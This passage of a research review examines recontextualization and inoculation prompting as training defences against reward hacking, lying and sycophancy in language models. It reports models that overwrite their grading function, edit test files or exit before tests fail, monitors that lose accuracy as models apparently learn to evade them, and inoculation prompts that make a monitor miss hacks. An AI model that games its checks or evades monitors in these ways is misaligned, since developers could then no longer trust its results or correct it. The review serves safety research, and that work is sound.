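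A 95% detector may be hard to get outside a laboratory. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves, and found that on unfamiliar kinds of cases the detectors barely beat models guided only by a prompt. A detector can always catch more lies by flagging more answers, but it then flags more honest ones too. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on answers from other models and applied it to those of an 8-billion-parameter model. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. In the team's experiment, a truthful answer scores 1 even if the detector flags it, so false alarms don't affect the score, but a real developer would have to pay someone to review them.

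If good detectors become available, they may reduce the need for recontextualization. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with a detector recall of 99%, the rate of undetected deception after ordinary training was 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model.

### Measured costs

The most consistent cost is in following instructions. The team measured it with IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey precise constraints.

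| Setting | Before training | Standard training | Recontextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | Baseline | Improved | Smaller gains or slight losses; down 0.9 points with Don't Exploit → Exploit |
| Lie detector, 70% recall | 68% | About 65% | As low as about 51% |
| Sycophancy | 60.1% | 57.6% | 55.4–55.5% |

The losses are small except in the lie-detector setting, where a drop of up to 17 points would matter to anyone using the model. Azarbal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. At the start, only a quarter of the model's answers were lies, but when the training prompt was Lie, every answer was paired with an instruction to lie. Training on so many answers that contradict their instructions could teach the model not to follow instructions. A generation prompt that prevents more lies also creates more of these contradictions.

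This explanation doesn't fit all the results. With the 95% detector, the model lied even less, so training under the Lie prompt should have looked even more like disobedience, yet instruction-following was no worse than after standard training. The original importance ratio may also have contributed, since the October version already reported the loss with the weak detector.

General knowledge declined less. The team tested the School of Reward Hacks models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and every version scored lower than the original model. Standard training with neutral prompts lost 3.7 points, and Don't Exploit → Neutral lost 1.3. Exploit → Neutral, which switches to a less permissive prompt for training, lost 13.6.

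Recontextualization also makes models less likely to misbehave when asked to. This is often welcome, but developers sometimes need a model to misbehave, for example to find loopholes in a coding environment or to train a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that a detector for a model's own answers should be trained on that model's own lies, which they collected by prompting it to deceive. Such lies would be harder to collect from a model that resists these prompts, although the recontextualized models still lied about 80% of the time when told to.

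### Limits the team expects

The team warns that training off-policy could weaken algorithms designed for on-policy data. The correction linked this concern to dropped updates. These helped in an environment where learning more meant lying more, but the team notes that they might hold a model back on harder tasks. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) similarly argues that clipping in general stops models from learning from some of their failures, and proposes an algorithm that keeps the clipped gradients. The recommended ratio should avoid the immediate clipping, though the answers remain off-policy. Another option the team lists is to leave the reinforcement learning update unchanged and add the recontextualized examples as a separate training objective.

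Cundy and Gleave provide independent evidence that off-policy training can both help and hurt. They compared GRPO, which learns from the model's own attempts, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector recall, apparently because the model had little chance to learn what fooled the detector. But DPO generally produces less capable models than on-policy methods do, and a model that explores less also finds fewer good solutions.

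The last concern is that the benefit may fade over long runs if the model comes to respond to both prompts in the same way, though the team had not observed this. After about 300 steps, an instruction to lie still produced far more lies than a neutral prompt. But the contrast between the honest and neutral prompts was already small, and the best pair in this setting, Honest → Neutral, depends on that contrast.

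## Objections and tests by other researchers

The direct evidence on recontextualization comes from the team that developed it. A short search of research papers and the web in December 2026 found no independent replication and no outside comparison with other methods. The search did not cover AI laboratories' own publications, so it may have missed a developer that tested or adopted the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the only outside paper from 2026 that the search found citing the method, discusses it as related work.

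Other researchers have studied inoculation prompting much more than recontextualization. In reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting uses the same permissive prompt to generate responses and to train on them (Lie → Lie). Results about it are therefore informative about permissive training prompts, but much less informative about combining them with a generation prompt that discourages misbehavior.

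### Mallen's objection

Alex Mallen, whom the team thanks for sharing ideas, has argued that inoculation prompting may work better than recontextualization. He began by asking why a general permission to hack worked well as an inoculation in Anthropic's on-policy reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific prompts when they trained on fixed datasets. One of their prompts asked for code that works only on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs.

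Mallen's explanation depends on why the model hacked. If a well-behaved model hacks after being asked to, the request is probably the reason. Rewarding the hack then plausibly strengthens its link to the request, so the model should mostly stop hacking when developers remove the request. In recontextualization, the model hacked without being asked, so there is less reason to expect training to link the hack to a request.

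Azarbal asked how this could work when the update has no access to the generation prompt. Mallen agreed that it has none and restated his point using two behaviors. Suppose A is the most likely way to hack when the prompt asks for hacking, and B is the most likely way under a neutral prompt. Inoculation prompting mostly produces A. Because the request already makes A more likely, training can reinforce A by increasing the request's influence. Recontextualization produces more of B, which the request does little to encourage, so training is more likely to reinforce B across all prompts.

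His extreme example is a transcript in which the model insults the user, paired with an instruction to hack the tests. The instruction doesn't account for the insult, so the model may learn to insult people.

This is a problem for the argument that rewarded misbehavior teaches the model little under a permissive prompt, because that argument assumes the prompt already makes the misbehavior likely. Suppose the request to hack makes A 90% likely and B 2% likely. In a simple choice between options, the push towards the rewarded option is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.1 for A and 0.98 for B. Rewarding B would therefore change the model about ten times as much as rewarding A.

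Azarbal replied that this made sense and was "a very clear story" for how on-policy inoculation prompting might outperform recontextualization. Another person, apparently also from the team, added that a model that hacks after being told not to may reason something like "I know I'm not supposed to do this, but I'll do it anyway", and that training would reinforce that reasoning too. This person concluded that recontextualization might be counterproductive in some situations, though its effects so far seemed positive.

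Mallen's argument is about how much harm each hack does, but recontextualization also reduces the number of hacks, which could matter more. If a model hacks in 1% of its answers when told not to and in 30% when told to, each recontextualized hack would have to do 30 times the damage to cancel the benefit. The team's experiment with School of Reward Hacks is some evidence against the objection. Hacking increased when the team used the "Exploit" prompt for both generation and training, and decreased when they generated with "Don't Exploit" and trained with "Exploit". But the experiment had one round of selection and measured the hacking it was targeting. Mallen is mostly concerned about broader misbehavior, which could appear in a longer run without affecting the hacking score.

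He suggested a hybrid, in which developers generate answers without the request but reject any that the model would be unlikely to give with it. This would remove B and keep A, but it would also remove many good answers. Under Honest → Lie, the instruction to lie makes honest answers unlikely, so the filter would reject the answers developers most want the model to learn. Applying the filter only to bad answers would avoid this, but developers would then need a way to recognize them.

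A longer training prompt might help instead. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment from reward hacking, includes inoculation prompts that list known exploits, such as exiting a program before any test can fail. One of them then asks the model to hack whenever it can, on the grounds that this will help developers find weak environments. A prompt like this could cover both A and B, but only if the person writing it has thought of B.

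### Suggestions from readers of the October post

Several readers wanted to apply recontextualization more selectively. One proposed changing the prompt only when a monitor flags an answer as a hack. Most answers would then stay on-policy, and the model would train on fewer examples that contradict their instructions. The robotics technique Hindsight Experience Replay similarly rewrites an instruction to match what the robot did.

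The monitor will miss subtle hacks, and training will reinforce them under the ordinary prompt. A commenter on the thread pointed out this weakness, but also saw a possible advantage over deleting the flagged answers. The model would learn some hacking in a context where someone had asked for it, which might reduce the effect of the hacks that the monitor missed. The approach seemed safer to Azarbal than penalizing flagged answers, which can push a model towards misbehavior that the monitor can't detect. The team's initial experiments on the idea had no clear result.

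Another reader suggested using a lightweight classifier to choose which prompts to recontextualize. Flattery or deception may be a risk in only a small part of a large training run, while the method's drawbacks would apply to all of it. Azarbal worried that a classifier might have the same blind spots as the reward, but thought developers could set a very low threshold and recontextualize anything remotely suspicious. The reader accepted this, since even halving the number of recontextualized prompts might justify running the classifier.

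A third proposal was to change the environment instead of the prompt. Developers could collect answers in an environment with few loopholes and train on them as if the model had been working in one with many. Azarbal liked the idea for tasks that have to expose something exploitable, such as visible unit tests. She also described a version without reward, in which a model attempts very hard tasks that offer no way to cheat, then trains on those attempts in an environment where cheating is possible. She was unsure whether this would work better than penalizing hacks in the environment that allows them, but it would not require designing a penalty that the model could learn to evade.

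The approach wouldn't cover deception, which needs no loophole in the environment. Another reply noted that the model would appear not to notice opportunities to hack, which might generalize in surprising ways. The reply compared this to the method's effect on instruction-following.

### Does the model only learn a trigger?

A different objection is that permissive training prompts might only teach a model to misbehave when it sees a particular piece of text, rather than make it better behaved. Riché and Warncke (2026) studied this possibility for inoculation prompting in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They call a behavior conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the behavior is substantially stronger with that pattern than across varied prompts without it. Any fixed pattern can have this effect, whatever the pattern means.

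They repeated seven experiments from earlier work on inoculation and added irrelevant training prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". If inoculation worked only through the meaning of the prompt, these prompts would have no effect. In five of the seven experiments, the irrelevant prompts significantly suppressed at least some of what the model was learning. In a sixth, which taught models to write in Spanish and in capital letters, they had the opposite effect. The seventh was inconclusive.

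The inoculation prompts also suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. In one experiment, the training answers were both French and playful, and a fixed request for playfulness made the trained model use less French as well as be less playful. Using thousands of rephrasings of the request, so that no single piece of text could act as a trigger, restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. But in most of the other experiments, rephrasing also brought back much of the bad behavior.

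Several of these experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In those experiments, even switching from one harmless system prompt to another between training and testing made models look substantially less misaligned. So an experiment that changes the prompt can seem to have fixed a model when it has only made the test less like the training data.

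Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine, though they could not determine the exact share in each case. Their evidence is limited to fairly weak models and one training run per condition. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the view that the prompt's meaning matters. In that study, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and prompts that asked for the bad trait did better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would not be expected if the prompt acted only as a trigger.

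According to a comment on the forum, Alex Cloud of Team Shard found that a model trained on harmful answers under an inoculation prompt behaved well without the prompt, but with it was more misaligned than it would have been without inoculation. A random string worked about as well as the inoculation prompt.

How far this applies to recontextualization depends on the prompt pair. Under Honest → Lie, the model could learn to lie only when it sees the added line, and would then look honest in a test with a neutral prompt. In the team's controls, irrelevant prompts did not reduce hacking with School of Reward Hacks, but random prompts worked about as well as real ones in the lie-detector setting. Azarbal told Riché and Warncke that the team had found similar results for irrelevant prompts "in a couple recontextualization settings", so the lie-detector result may not be an isolated case.

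Two of the team's other results are harder to explain with a trigger. With School of Reward Hacks, test prompts that encouraged exploits didn't undo the benefit. In the sycophancy experiment, Don't-Be-Sycophantic → Neutral succeeded. That pair uses the same neutral prompt for training and testing, so a missing trigger can't make the model look better than it is. The case for a trigger is therefore strongest for pairs such as Honest → Lie and Neutral → Lie. Training models with these pairs, using many rephrasings of the permissive prompt, would be a good test.

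Recontextualization also has an advantage here in principle, because it includes good answers under the permissive prompt and so directly trains the model to behave well under that prompt. Inoculation prompting on a fixed dataset of bad answers trains the model only on bad behavior under the permissive prompt.

After deployment, users could type an inoculation prompt themselves, which might bring back the behavior it was meant to suppress. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* tested a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. In the experiments where the test was informative, typing the original English prompt still produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time. Replacing the prompt with an invented token that users can't type reduced this to at most 8%, but the method hides the behavior instead of removing it. Users also don't need the exact words of the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity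 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that suppressed behavior is more likely to return under prompts that produce internal activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts do this.

A sycophantic model that stops agreeing with a false claim may still not correct it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely led to genuine correction on a benchmark about greatest common divisors. Recontextualization might do better because its generation prompt can elicit corrections for the model to learn from. The recontextualization paper's sycophancy experiment doesn't settle this because it measured flattery and general quality in chat answers.

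### Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning

The lie-detector experiment included Lie → Lie as one version of standard training. A reader who saw this as inoculation prompting was surprised that it performed so poorly. Azarbal answered that on-policy inoculation had not been shown to reduce the behavior that training rewards. The instruction to lie may make each lie less harmful to learn from, but the extra lies it produces partly offset this benefit.

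Azarbal cited Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, in which Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings. By her account, models trained with inoculation prompting still hacked, but did not develop the broader misalignment. That is a success, but recontextualization aims to stop the model from learning the hack at all.

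In December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested whether inoculation could prevent reward hacking itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems in an environment where the model could define the function that graded its own code. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole after about 80–100 of the 200 training steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still overwrote the grading function.

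Inoculation prompting protected only partially, and the results varied a lot between runs. Some models rarely hacked at test time, while others learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, and it also reduced coding performance the most.

Penalizing hacks worked better. With a perfect monitor, a penalty kept hacking at about 0%, and the models even solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. A penalty based on a probe of the model's activations also prevented hacking, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. These results support the objection that developers should repair the training signal when they can. However, in runs where hacking emerged, monitors became about 16 percentage points less accurate during training, possibly because the model was learning to evade them.

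The same study offers some independent support for the team's August experiment on clean answers. When Wong and colleagues used a perfect monitor to exclude every successful hack from training, hacking still rose to 0.9%. The model kept learning to overwrite the grading function in otherwise correct answers, which the filter let through.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares inoculation with other methods in this environment. It tests each model under four system prompts, including one that forbids hacking. The table gives the range of average results across these prompts.

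| Method | Hacking rate | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 37–43% |
| Standard GRPO | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| GRPO with a stronger KL penalty | 0% | 39–42% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

Inoculation did badly on both measures, and its hacking rate again varied widely between runs. The ordinary KL penalty stopped the hacking but also stopped most of the learning. Azarbal and colleagues described the same tradeoff in their comparison with regularization.

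The best method was Zhao and colleagues' own, persona-preserving regularization, which trains the model under one system prompt while penalizing changes to its behavior under the default prompt. Like recontextualization, it doesn't require developers to detect hacks or change the task reward. They also don't have to guess what the misbehavior will be. A fair test of recontextualization would now have to include this method. Azarbal has said she wants to try recontextualization in this environment, which resembles the overwriting task in the team's ICML abstract.

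Inoculation looked better in another environment. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing the files. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model hacked in over 96% of its answers.

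With inoculation prompting, hacking nearly disappeared once the request to hack was removed from the prompt. However, the rate of correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. That rate kept improving when hacking was penalized. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data worked best, with about 78% of puzzles solved.

The results may differ partly because this model had already seen the hack before reinforcement learning began, whereas Qwen3-4B had to discover its loophole during training. A request to hack could then easily elicit the behavior from this model, and inoculation should work best in that case.

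Khalifa and colleagues also tried prompts that prohibited editing the tests. This is close to using a generation prompt that discourages misbehavior, but without switching to a more permissive prompt for training. Both prompts quickly suppressed the hacking, but the stricter one reduced correct solutions to zero and the milder one left them at around 40%. Recontextualization depends on getting good answers from prompts like these, so a badly chosen generation prompt could leave few good answers to train on.

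### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. Its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the method among the company's measures against reward hacking, used "in our highest-risk settings". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the method as a backup against misaligned generalization, secondary to checks on training environments and monitoring of the training data. The company believes it has reduced but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking in that model.

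According to the Mythos report, inoculation prompts also have a practical drawback because they can cause a training monitor to miss reward hacks. In a test on a set of realistic reward hacks, Anthropic's monitor caught about 90% of them. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. A monitor for recontextualized training could make the same mistake if it were given the training prompt. Developers could give it the generation prompt instead, under which the hack would still count as a violation.
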